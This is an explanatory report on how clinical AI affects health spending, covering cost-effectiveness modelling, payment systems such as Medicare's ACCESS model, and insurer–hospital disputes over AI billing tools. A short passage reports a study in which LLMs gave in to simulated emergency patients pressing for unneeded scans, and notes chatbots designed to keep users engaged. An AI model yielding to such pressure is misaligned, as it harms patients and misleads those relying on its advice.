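*AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) examined a virtual urgent-care service in which doctors could see an AI's suggested prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals during video visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of 461 visits and the doctors' decisions in 67.1%, according to Physicians Practice (2026). This suggests that AI can give good advice about what to order, although the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The researchers didn't know whether the doctors had looked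 at the AI's recommendations, so the study can't show whether the AI changed what doctors ordered.

### Patients who ask a chatbot first

AI can also affect spending before a patient reaches a clinic. About 16% of American adults say they ask a chatbot for health advice at least once a month, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. A chatbot might reassure someone who would otherwise have gone to an emergency department, or alarm someone who would have stayed home.

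If 160 of 1,000 adults consult a chatbot in a month, and its advice leads ten to see a doctor unnecessarily and keeps six others from an unnecessary visit, there will be four more visits that month. Most LLMs in *Sense and Sensitivity* recommended too much care more often than physicians did, which suggests that visits might rise. But people don't always follow a chatbot's advice. Ranji describes an experiment in which volunteers read common medical scenarios and decided whether and where to seek care. Such experiments measure what people say they would do, so researchers would need medical records to learn how many visits chatbots cause or prevent.

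Patients can also push an AI towards unnecessary care. *SycoEval-EM* simulated emergency patients who pressed LLMs for care they didn't need. The LLMs gave in to requests for scans 16.8 percentage points more often than to requests for care with more immediate dangers. This may be because the harm from an unnecessary scan is delayed and uncertain. Commercial incentives could make this worse. Owens and Bettelheim quote UCSF physician Robert Wachter as saying that developers build consumer chatbots "to be sticky", so a chatbot may do more to keep people using it than to improve their health.

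### Trials that record every order and result

To find out how AI affects orders, researchers could ask clinicians to make a provisional plan, then decide at random whether to show them an LLM's plan. They would record every order and result, then track each patient's bills and health for at least six months to capture any further tests and treatment that the first orders led to.

The trial would have to be large to measure those later costs. Suppose AI adds $20 to the average cost of tests and referrals ordered at a visit, and that cost has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies between patients) of $300. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 7,000 visits to detect the increase. If researchers count all spending over six months, a few patients with very expensive care could raise the standard deviation to $2,000. Detecting the same $20 would take more than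 300,000 patients, and even more if researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients.

Even that trial wouldn't show what the tests clinicians rejected would have found. When an AI recommends a test and the clinician sees no strong reason for or against it, researchers could randomly assign patients to have the test or not. Doctors would have reason to order the test more often if the tested patients stayed healthier, but those who ordered nothing would have been right if the tested patients only had more follow-up appointments.

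## How economic evaluations of clinical AI are built, and how reliable they are

Few researchers can afford a trial that tracks the bills of 300,000 patients, so most claims about whether medical AI is worth its cost come from economic models. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards* (Husereau, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines an economic evaluation as a comparison of the costs and consequences of alternative courses of action. Researchers can do one alongside a trial, but *Economic Value of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Teali, Kolasa and colleagues) found that 27 of 34 evaluations of medical AI used models instead, and that most of the 34 favoured the AI.

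### Comparator, perspective and time horizon

An evaluation starts with the comparator, the care that patients would get without the AI. AI eye screening looks like good value compared with an ophthalmologist in Norway, but not with a trained grader in Shanghai. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 evaluations of AI that tailors care to the individual patient, most of it diagnostic. AI was worth about $665 less per person when compared with the best alternative instead of usual care. In 35% of the economic models, the comparator wasn't the best one available.

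An evaluation's perspective determines whose costs it counts. About three-quarters of these evaluations took the health system's perspective, which leaves out patients' travel and lost wages. That perspective may also be of little use to a single hospital. In AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*, Anna Barnes, who is evaluating AI in three cancer pathways at a London hospital trust, says a finance director needs to know which budget pays for the AI and which one gets the saving.

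The time horizon is the period over which an evaluation counts costs and health effects. A year or two may be enough for software that only speeds up reading, but someone disabled by a stroke can need care for decades. Evaluations also discount future costs and QALYs, counting them for less the later they come. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* includes one British model that discounted health by about 3.5% a year and another that used 1.5%. A QALY gained 20 years from now counts as 0.50 at the higher rate and 0.74 at the lower one. The choice of rate matters most for screening, where the health system pays for the software now and prevents deaths much later.

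Some evaluations don't use QALYs. A cost-minimisation analysis assumes that health outcomes are the same with or without the AI and compares only costs. A budget impact analysis estimates what a payer will spend over the next few years. One budget impact analysis predicted that AI for finding an irregular heartbeat would save British health and social services up to £80.4 million over three years. Dental models count the years a tooth survives, so their results are hard to compare with those outside dentistry.

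### How a model produces QALYs

A decision tree follows patients through a short series of events. It might divide patients by whether they have the disease, then by their test result, then by their treatment. Each path ends in a cost and a number of QALYs. The model multiplies these by the share of patients who follow that path and adds up the results.

Decision trees get unwieldy when a disease can progress over many years, so researchers often use a Markov model instead. It sorts simulated patients into health states and moves some of them from one state to another each year. Markov models were the most common type in the 17 evaluations of AI for cancer that Zhang, Wang and colleagues reviewed in *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations*.

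Suppose 1,000 people have an early-stage disease. Each year, 20% of those with early disease progress to advanced disease, and 20% of those with advanced disease die. A year with early disease is worth 0.9 QALYs, and a year with advanced disease is worth 0.5. Suppose AI leads to earlier treatment, which cuts the yearly rate of progression to 10%.

| | Early disease | Advanced disease | Dead | QALYs that year |
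|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 without AI | 800 | 200 | 0 | 820 |
| Year 1 with AI | 900 | 100 | 0 | 860 |
| Year 2 without AI | 640 | 320 | 40 | 736 |
| Year 2 with AI | 810 | 170 | 20 | 814 |

AI adds 118 QALYs over the two years, or about 0.12 per person. The whole gain comes from the assumption that earlier treatment halves the rate of progression, and running the model doesn't test that assumption.

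The table counts people by their state at the end of each year, although people actually change state throughout the year. Modellers can adjust for this with a half-cycle correction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that evaluations of cancer AI sometimes left out this correction, results for different groups of patients, and checks on data quality.

### One AI, three answers

The ICER is the extra cost of using AI, ΔC, divided by the number of QALYs it adds, ΔQ. A negative ICER is ambiguous. It can mean that AI saves money and improves health, or that it costs more and makes health worse. Researchers therefore often calculate the net monetary benefit (NMB) as well. This values the health gain at the willingness-to-pay threshold, λ, and subtracts the extra cost:

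NMB = (λ × ΔQ) − ΔC

AI is cost-effective if its NMB is above zero.

Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have a disease. AI costs $5 a scan and raises sensitivity from 74% to 80%, so doctors find six more cases. Each of these six patients gains half a QALY from earlier treatment, which costs the same as later treatment would have. In total, the AI costs $50,000 and adds 3 QALYs, so its ICER is about $16,700 per QALY.

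If specificity falls by one percentage point, there are 99 more false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people. At $1,000 each, they cost $99,000, and the ICER rises to about $49,700.

Finally, suppose three of the six extra cases are overdiagnosed, and each of those three people receives $20,000 of needless treatment. Only the other three people benefit, and the ICER is about $139,300.

| | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER | NMB at $50,000 per QALY | NMB at $100,000 per QALY |
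|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher sensitivity only | $50,000 | 3 | $16,700 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| With more false alarms | $149,000 | 3 | $49,700 | $1,000 | $151,000 |
| With overdiagnosis too | $209,000 | 1.5 | $139,300 | −$134,000 | −$59,000 |

The AI's price and sensitivity are the same in every row. An evaluation that reported only the top row would be arithmetically correct, but a hospital that relied on it could still make a bad purchase.

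### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test, shows how much the result depends on each input. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. The analysis here starts from the version with more false alarms and no overdiagnosis, which costs $49,700 per QALY.

| Input | Range | ICER |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI per scan | $3 to $10 | $43,000 to $66,300 |
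| Fall in specificity | 0 to 2 points | $16,700 to $82,700 |
| Sensitivity with AI | 83% to 77% | $33,100 to $99,300 |
| QALYs gained per extra case | 1 to 0.25 | $24,800 to $99,300 |

With these ranges, the software's price matters least of the four, although it is the only one a buyer can know for certain.

A probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, drawing each at random from a plausible range, and repeats this thousands of times. Researchers often report the share of runs with a positive NMB as the probability that AI is cost-effective. One German model of lung cancer screening used up to 30,000 runs. But more runs can't correct for something the model leaves out, such as overdiagnosis, which the Swedish mammography model omits.

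Researchers can also calculate the highest price at which AI is still worth buying. In the example with more false alarms, AI is cost-effective at a threshold of $50,000 if it costs no more than $5.10 a scan. It wouldn't save money even if it were free, because the false alarms alone cost $99,000.

The price at which AI stops saving money is easy to confuse with the price at which it stops being cost-effective. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* reports that AI in the German lung model saved $68 per patient and remained cost-saving up to a price of about $1,240 a scan. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the AI was already very expensive. The $1,240 is more likely the price at which the AI stops being cost-effective, in which case a hospital would have to pay far less to save money.

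### What recent reviews found

Several reviews since August 2025 have collected these evaluations. The largest is *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, *Value in Health*, May 2026). Van Kessel, in *A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026), is the most sceptical about savings. Lucy Gregory, a health economist at the consultancy Hardian Health, presented a European Commission-funded review of radiology AI, which AuntMinnieEurope reported on.

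| Review | What it covers | Results that favour AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* | 19 studies | Most |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 48 studies | 41 of 46 comparisons (89%) |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 17 studies of cancer | Main results favourable, sensitivity analyses inconsistent |
| Godoy Junior and colleagues | 117 studies | Most |
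| Teali and colleagues | 34 studies | 27 of the 30 that gave an ICER |
| Gregory's review, in AuntMinnieEurope | 31 studies of radiology | Nearly all |
| Van Kessel | 98 evaluations | 36%, or 44% of the better studies |

Van Kessel's figure is so much lower partly because the review sorts each result by whether health got better or worse and whether costs went up or down. Under that method, AI that improves health at a higher cost isn't clearly favourable, because someone has to decide whether the gain is worth the money. Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted such a result as favourable if it fell below the original study's cost-effectiveness threshold. Teali and colleagues counted a study if AI was cost-effective from at least one perspective or in at least one scenario. If only AI that saved money is counted, Zhang, Lin and colleagues' figure drops from 89% to 56%. Van Kessel also included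 a wider range of AI, which may explain the rest of the gap.

Even when evaluations find AI beneficial, the gain per person is small. The median in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' review was 0.006 QALYs, or about two days of healthy life, with a saving of $26. Across millions of people, that could be worthwhile, but a small error in the inputs could eliminate it. Van Kessel concludes that the evidence shows AI can be good value but can't yet support forecasts of savings in the hundreds of billions, such as McKinsey's estimate for the United States.

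The reviews aren't independent either. They searched many of the same databases over overlapping years, and several must have counted the same studies. Two of them, for example, include a model of AI that checks whether tuberculosis patients take their medicine. The published models may also be more favorable than the unpublished ones, because nobody has to publish a model that makes a product look bad.

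The reviews also disagree about quality. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* rates its 19 studies highly, at 21 to 27 out of 28 on a general checklist for economic evaluations. One of the 19 is a conceptual framework that doesn't evaluate any particular AI. Von Gerich, Helenius and colleagues, in *Scoping review on the economic aspects of machine learning applications in healthcare*, scored 18 studies of AI in actual use against a newer checklist with extra questions about AI. The average study met 39.6% of the criteria. It did fairly well on ordinary economic details (64.1%) but badly on details about the AI (21.3%), so a paper can cover the economics respectably without explaining what the software does or what it costs.

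### Accuracy on paper and in the clinic

Most models take the AI's accuracy from past records or test cases. Godoy Junior and colleagues found that 63% of the tools were at level 4 or 5 on a nine-point readiness scale, meaning they were still in early development with little testing in real use. Tom Lawrence, a data scientist at NICE, told the conference where Gregory spoke that the accuracy studies he sees are often small and unrepresentative. If sensitivity rose by three points in practice instead of six, the ICER in the example with more false alarms would double.

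None of the 34 studies in Teali and colleagues' review reported how the patients whose data trained the AI differed from the patients it would be used on. An AI trained on data from a hospital, where disease is common and often advanced, may do worse in a screening programme.

Modellers also tend to assume that clinicians do what the AI suggests. Only six of the 50 datasets that Zhang, Lin and colleagues analysed allowed for clinicians who didn't. If clinicians in the worked example act on half of the AI's extra findings, right and wrong alike, they find three extra cases and cause about 50 extra false alarms. The software still costs $50,000, so the ICER rises from $49,700 to $66,300. Compliance can be far from perfect in practice. In Nairobi, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed.

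### Missing costs

The price of the software is only part of what a hospital pays. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, lists IT integration, cybersecurity, training and checking the AI on local data among the hidden costs that current models largely leave out, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*. Godoy Junior and colleagues found that 28% of evaluations included the cost of implementing the AI and 57% the cost of running it. In Gregory's review, fewer than half of the evaluations included the cost of adopting the tool. Von Gerich and colleagues judged that 16 of 18 studies failed to account properly for the cost of buying, setting up or maintaining the AI, even though it was already in use.

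Fixed costs raise the cost per scan most at small clinics. If setting up the AI in the example costs $30,000, that adds $3 a scan in a programme that does 10,000 scans, and the ICER rises from $49,700 to $59,700. In a clinic that does 1,000 scans, it adds $30 a scan, and the ICER rises to about $149,700. Isabel Molwitz, a radiologist in Hamburg who led another review, warns that software which is economical in a national screening programme may not be economical in a small private practice. Barnes has found that British hospital trusts organise care so differently that a national cost model rarely fits more than one hospital.

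Molwitz also told RSNA that models often show lower costs than real-world data do. Leaving costs out of a model would produce that pattern, but there is little real-world data to check the models against. Only about 1% of the 1,879 studies her team screened quantified economic outcomes. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* reports that thousands of hospitals use stroke AI, yet nobody has published a prospective study of what it costs them and how many QALYs it adds.

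### Sponsorship

Companies that make clinical AI have an interest in favourable evaluations. Hardian Health, which advises such companies, tells them in *What is the best way of assessing the economic value of AI* that economic evidence can give them an advantage over competitors. Its example is Gleamer, which set its software for finding broken bones apart from rivals by publishing economic evidence and was recently sold for $270 million.

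So far, there is only weak statistical evidence that sponsorship changes the results of AI evaluations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that studies funded by for-profit companies valued AI at $248 more per person than publicly funded ones, which they describe as a concern. But the plausible range runs from $972 less to $1,469 more, so chance could easily explain the difference. They also found that AI looked better value the more it cost, which may be due to a single $597 genetic test for the risk of opioid addiction. These calculations use only 31 studies, so one unusual product can have a large effect.

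It may be more useful to look at the choices a sponsor could influence. An evaluation that compares AI with outdated care and leaves out the cost of installation will tend to favour the AI, whoever funds the study.

### Performance and prices that never change

Many economic models assume that an AI will be as accurate in 20 years as it is today. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* argues that such models may overstate the benefit because they ignore how AI learns and improves. That reasoning seems backwards, since ignoring future improvement would understate the benefit. These models overstate the benefit if the AI becomes less accurate, which can happen when a hospital replaces its scanners or starts to see different patients.

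The care that AI is compared with can change too. Doctors may improve, or a new drug may make early diagnosis less important. Heart blood-flow software had disappointing results in England partly because CT scans had already become the usual first test by the time the trial began.

The future price of the software is also unknown. It may fall as competitors arrive, or rise once a hospital depends on one supplier. Molwitz recommends fixed-price contracts over paying for each use. A fixed price makes the bill predictable, but the hospital pays the full amount even if few doctors use the AI.

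### The CHEERS-AI standard

The CHEERS-AI reporting checklist now covers many of these gaps. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) adds ten items to the 28 in Husereau and colleagues' general standard and expands eight of the original items.

The team drew 30 ideas from 41 published evaluations and put 26 of them to a panel of experts. In the first of three survey rounds, 58 people rated how important each idea was, and 31 of them took part in the last round. A smaller group then met to settle the remaining disagreements, and patient representatives checked the wording.

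Under CHEERS-AI, the researchers should report:

- which version of the AI they evaluated, and whether it is fixed or keeps learning
- whether a clinician can overrule it
- how its developers trained and validated it, and how the training data differ from the patients in the evaluation
- where the estimate of its effect comes from, and how it is supposed to improve health
- what it costs to buy, install and maintain
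- how features of the AI add to the uncertainty of the result

When the team tried the checklist on nine published evaluations, five items weren't adequately reported in any of them. Reviewers have since found similar gaps. In *The Health Economic Case for AI in Radiology*, Gregory, Zanca and colleagues report that only a third of 24 radiology evaluations scored above 70 out of 100, and 42% didn't report the type of model used.

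Some of the criticism based on the CHEERS-AI checklist is too harsh. Teali and colleagues list it as a gap that none of the 34 studies they reviewed modelled how the AI learns over time. That checklist item applies only to AI that learns in use, and Elvidge and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet observed a medical AI becoming more effective that way.

The bigger limitation is that CHEERS-AI covers only reporting. Researchers can meet it by stating that they assumed perfect compliance and no overdiagnosis, and the ICER will still be wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues want a separate standard for conducting evaluations. Until one exists, a high score means only that readers can find the assumptions, which they still have to judge for themselves.

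### When a model is the right tool

No trial could test 1,100 cut-offs for an eye-screening AI, as the Chinese model did, or run for 40 years to add up a generation's lifetime costs. A model can also extend a trial's results. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026), for example, used data from a large prospective trial to estimate the lifetime costs and QALYs of AI in British breast screening.

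Models are also useful early on. Hardian Health says that data on 30 patients can be enough to begin one. Thirty patients are far too few to show whether an AI is worth buying, but they may be enough to show which unknown matters most. In the worked example, a developer would learn that avoiding a one-point fall in specificity is worth more than cutting the price by $2.

An economic model can't establish whether clinicians will follow the AI or whether the extra cases it finds are dangerous. Researchers have to measure both, because they are inputs to the model.

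Gregory suggests replacing the cost per QALY with the cost per correct diagnosis, which would be quicker to measure because it doesn't require years of follow-up. This would reward accuracy, but it would count overdiagnoses the same as useful diagnoses. In the example with more false alarms, testing costs about $24,800 per extra correct diagnosis, whether all six patients benefit or only three. The measure might work better for broken bones, which doctors nearly always need to treat, than for cancer screening.

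### Whether a trial is worth its cost

Value-of-information analysis uses a model to estimate how much a health system would gain from better evidence. It has its own reporting standard, CHEERS-VOI. The idea is that evidence is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. An upper limit on its value is

value of perfect information = average NMB if we decide after learning the truth − average NMB of the best decision now

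Suppose nobody knows whether half of the extra cases found by the AI with more false alarms are overdiagnosed, or none are. The health system thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and will pay up to $100,000 per QALY. For every 10,000 people, the AI is worth $151,000 if none of the extra cases are overdiagnosed and −$59,000 if half are. The average is $46,000, so the best decision now is to buy it.

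If a perfect trial first showed whether the AI causes overdiagnosis, the health system would buy it only if it didn't. The system would gain $151,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $75,500. The trial's information is therefore worth $29,500 per 10,000 people.

Whether that justifies a trial depends on how many people the decision affects. If the country will screen 5 million people before a new product replaces this one, perfect information is worth $14.75 million, and a $10 million trial could pay for itself. If it will screen 200,000, perfect information is worth only $590,000, so the trial isn't worth running.

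The threshold also matters. At $50,000 per QALY, the AI is worth only $1,000 per 10,000 people if there is no overdiagnosis and loses $134,000 if there is, so the health system should turn it down. Perfect information is worth just $500 per 10,000 people, because even a finding of no overdiagnosis would barely make the AI worth buying.

Real trials leave some uncertainty, so their results are worth less than perfect information. They also take time. If the country screens a million people a year for five years and the trial takes three years, only the last 2 million people can benefit from its results. The value of the information then falls to $5.9 million, and the $10 million trial is no longer worth its cost unless its results also apply to the next version of the software.

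## How health systems pay for clinical AI, and what has happened to spending

In the United States, payment for clinical AI may come as a fee for each use or as a temporary bonus on top of a hospital's usual payment, and some AI brings no extra payment. There is little data on how these payments have affected spending on diagnosis, but much more on AI that helps hospitals write their bills.

### Payment routes in the United States

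American doctors and hospitals bill insurers with numbered codes that the American Medical Association maintains. A new service often starts with a temporary code, which lets insurers track its use but doesn't guarantee payment. It can get a permanent code once it is widely used and has enough published evidence, and Medicare then usually sets a national fee.

| Example | Route | What Medicare pays |
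|---|---|---|
| Autonomous eye screening | Permanent code since 2021 | A few tens of dollars per examination |
| CT blood-flow analysis | Temporary codes from 2018, permanent code since 2024 | About $1,000 per analysis in a hospital outpatient department |
| Stroke alerts | Temporary add-on from October 2020, since ended | Up to $1,040 per patient |
| Software that marks mammograms | No separate payment since 2017 | Nothing beyond the fee for the mammogram |

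The fee for blood-flow analysis is high enough to affect whether the software saves money. If it took about four analyses to avoid one heart test, as it did in England, Medicare would pay around $4,000 for each test avoided, more than most heart tests cost.

Stroke software was paid for differently, through a temporary add-on to the fixed sum Medicare pays for each hospital stay, which is based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. The add-on covers 65% of a new technology's cost or 65% of the amount by which the stay costs more than the fixed sum, whichever is less. If a stay costs $600 more than the fixed sum, the hospital gets up to $390. The add-on normally lasts two or three years, after which the hospital must pay for the software out of the fixed sum.

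Where clinics receive no separate payment for using AI, as with mammography, they can recover its cost only by working faster, attracting more patients or charging patients directly. Some American clinics charge women for an AI reading.

A billing code doesn't guarantee wide use either. Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* in 2023 that only two kinds of medical AI had passed 10,000 American insurance claims, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease. Claims data don't include AI that clinics don't bill for separately, so they understate how much AI hospitals use.

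Medicare calculates most doctors' fees from the doctor's work and the cost of staff, supplies and equipment. Software billed per patient doesn't fit this formula well, and Medicare asked for advice on how to pay for software and AI when it proposed its 2026 fees. For 2026, Medicare also cut the payment for doctors' work by 2.5% for most services not billed by time, including reading scans, because it assumes doctors get faster at them. A cut like this lets insurers benefit from the time AI saves, but it also applies to clinics that don't use AI.

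### England and Japan

In England, NICE compares a technology's benefits and costs with those of current care. It can recommend the technology for routine use, allow its use while the makers collect more evidence, or confine it to research. NICE fully recommended CT blood-flow software and conditionally recommended AI for finding polyps. Hospitals generally don't have to buy software that NICE recommends, although the health service must fund drugs that pass a full NICE appraisal. Central funding for the blood-flow software was an exception meant to speed up adoption.

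US law, by contrast, bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover, so AI can have a billing code and a fee before anyone has shown that it is worth the price. NICE can also get costs wrong, as it did with the savings it predicted from blood-flow software, but its conditional approvals at least come with a date for reviewing the evidence.

Japan adds the payment for AI to the fee for a procedure. Since June 2024, hospitals that meet certain standards have received an extra ¥600, or about $4, for a colonoscopy only when the doctor uses AI to look for polyps and removes one. The sum is probably too small to change many decisions, but it rewards removing tiny polyps that would seldom have become cancer.

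### Medicare's ACCESS model

In July 2026, Medicare began a ten-year trial programme called ACCESS, which pays organisations for improving the health of people with chronic diseases, whatever technology they use. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set the rates until the end of 2027 in *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*.

| Conditions | First year of care | Later years |
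|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, unhealthy cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, disease from clogged arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

These amounts are the most an organisation can earn per patient per year. For someone with diabetes, Medicare's share of the $420 is $336, and the patient owes the other $84 unless the organisation waives it. Medicare pays half of its share, $168, in monthly instalments and holds back the other half until the year of care is over.

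An organisation earns the full amount only if at least half of its patients finish the year having met all their required targets. For blood pressure, the systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) must end below 130 or at least 15 points lower than it started. A patient who starts at 160 therefore meets this target at 145, although that is still high.

A patient who misses any target or drops out counts as a failure. If 70% of patients meet their blood pressure target and 70% meet their weight target, and the two are unrelated, only 49% meet both. Anderson, Couture and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities for Technology-Enabled Care*, describe two large studies of remote blood pressure monitoring that kept 50% to 75% of their patients. An organisation that kept 60% would need 83% of them to meet every target to reach a 50% success rate overall.

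The rules are lenient in other ways. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so people who enrol after an unusually high reading will tend to have a lower one later, whatever the treatment. Organisations treating pain or depression can also report success up to 180 days before the year ends, and a later relapse doesn't cancel that result.

The payment doesn't cover medicines, laboratory tests or scans, which unaffiliated organisations bill to Medicare separately. If an organisation's AI recommends too many tests, Medicare pays for them. Medicare reduces the payment if patients get too much substitute care elsewhere, but substitute care mostly means services that start new care for the same condition, such as a psychiatric evaluation for someone already enrolled for depression. Total spending could therefore rise even though the fees are low.

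According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the government can make ACCESS permanent if it improves care without raising costs, or lowers costs without harming care. The first patients will finish their year in July 2027, and organisations then have 60 days to report, so full results are unlikely before that autumn.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Medicare had accepted 160 organisations into its ACCESS model by mid-September, according to *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* lists among them the AI doctor company Doctronic, Aledade, which supports accountable care organisations, and Whoop, which makes wearable health trackers. Omada Health and Hinge Health, two large digital health companies, chose not to apply.

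The ACCESS payment rates were lower than the industry had expected. Fierce Healthcare reported that the research firm Capstone had warned that participants might lose money. A co-founder of Empirical Health, which joined ACCESS, told Axios that the rates work if software provides most of the care and doctors supervise. Companies that rely more on human labour may have stayed out because of the rates. ACCESS will therefore test volunteers that rely heavily on software, and the results may not apply to an ordinary clinic.

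Medicare plans to add chronic lung disease, addiction and help with quitting tobacco to its ACCESS payment model in 2027 (Vaidya, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, 2026). Insurers covering 165 million Americans have promised to offer similar payment by January 2028 (CMS, *Innovation Insight*, 2026).

ACCESS pays for managing conditions that patients already have. It could therefore show whether paying for results makes AI-assisted treatment cheaper, but not whether it does the same for AI that reads scans. Even for treatment, the effect on spending depends heavily on the product. According to Axios, PHTI estimates that remote monitoring for diabetes raises insurers' spending by about $2,000 per user a year, while digital care for digestive problems lowers it by nearly $1,900.

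### What insurers say AI has added to hospital bills

The most detailed claims about AI and actual spending concern software that writes up visits and assigns billing codes. Medicare and many private insurers pay hospitals a fixed sum per stay, which is higher if the patient has complications or other illnesses. AI can search notes and laboratory results for conditions that raise the payment.

Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 for a simple stay and $15,000 for a complex one. If the number of complex stays rises from 50 to 55 out of 100, the insurer pays $25,000 (2%) more, even if the patients are no sicker and receive the same care.

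The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US insurers, has published several estimates of the cost. Its members pay these bills, so they would gain if the estimates led regulators or hospitals to accept lower payments.

| Published | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $22 million | One anaemia code in maternity stays, 2022–2025 |
| March 2026 | $2.3 billion | Inpatient and outpatient care nationwide, over three years |
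| September 2026 | $942 million | Blue Cross plans, 2023–2025 |

The $2.3 billion consists of $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, according to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*. About 70% of the $942 million came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for the stay, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

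Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, used insurance claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to measure how often hospitals recorded anaemia from blood loss in women giving birth, and how often those hospitals gave transfusions, a common treatment. They separated hospitals where the recorded anaemia rate had grown by more than 30% from the rest.

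| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growth hospitals: anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growth hospitals, anaemia diagnoses rose by 8.3 percentage points and transfusions by only 0.4. The added diagnoses could still be correct, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, which the study didn't count. These hospitals also diagnosed anaemia much less often than the others in 2022, so they may have been missing real cases then, but by 2025 they were diagnosing it much more often than the others.

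An insurer's audit gives stronger evidence of false diagnoses. One hospital system recorded anaemia in 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. When the insurer checked a set of maternity records with an obstetrician, fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. However, the insurer did the audit itself and chose this hospital system because its numbers were so unusual.

It is harder to show that AI caused the increase. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals by how fast their coding had changed, not by whether they used AI. They infer AI's role from the timing and from announcements by hospitals and software companies. They also cite research showing that hospitals were already recording more severe illness between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI was available. A good estimate of AI's effect would have to subtract that earlier trend.

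The association's figures are also hard to reconcile. Wennberg and colleagues report that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024 in plans covering 62 million people, and attribute about a fifth of the rise to coding. If inpatient care costs $1,000 per member a year (a round figure for illustration), coding added roughly $1.1 billion for those members in one year, more than the $663 million that the association links to AI nationwide over three years. The association may be attributing only part of the rise in coding to AI.

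All these sums are small compared with total health spending, which grew by about $390 billion in 2025. Even if the entire $2.3 billion had been added that year, it would account for about 0.6% of the growth.

### How hospitals and software companies reply

Hospitals say their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics. It reports a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are. That measure is based partly on the disputed codes, so it would rise even if only the coding had changed. Ageing can't explain why anaemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals in three years and hardly changed at others.

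The association's better argument is that the higher payment may be what the contract intended, if AI records real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out. Software companies make the same case in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), an expert on the hospitals' side also says the increase reflects better documentation. Under US coding rules, a secondary diagnosis can count if staff evaluated or monitored it, even if they didn't treat it. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective* accuses the insurers of misunderstanding these rules.

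Hospitals also accuse insurers of exaggerated coding. Private Medicare plans receive more money for sicker members, and the American Hospital Association cites an official estimate that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to the plans. That would be far more than the amount insurers attribute to hospitals' AI, but it doesn't show that hospitals' coding is accurate.

### The Peterson institute's findings

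*Administrative AI*, published in April 2026 by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), concludes that hospitals' and doctors' use of AI is increasing billing and inflating medical spending. It draws on a private workshop held in January, with much the same kinds of participants as the later workshop on high blood pressure. PHTI neither bills for care nor pays for it, but the paper relies partly on the Blue Cross research, so it isn't fully independent support for the insurers' claim.

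Other evidence comes from Suki, a software company that sells AI scribes. US insurers pay for office visits at five levels of complexity. According to a report on Suki's products, after one health system adopted an AI scribe, level 5 visits by existing patients rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7%, which brought in an extra $1,004 per clinician per month. Wennberg and colleagues mention another company that advertises an extra $13,000 per clinician per year. These companies may exaggerate to win customers, but they and the insurers agree that the software raises bills.

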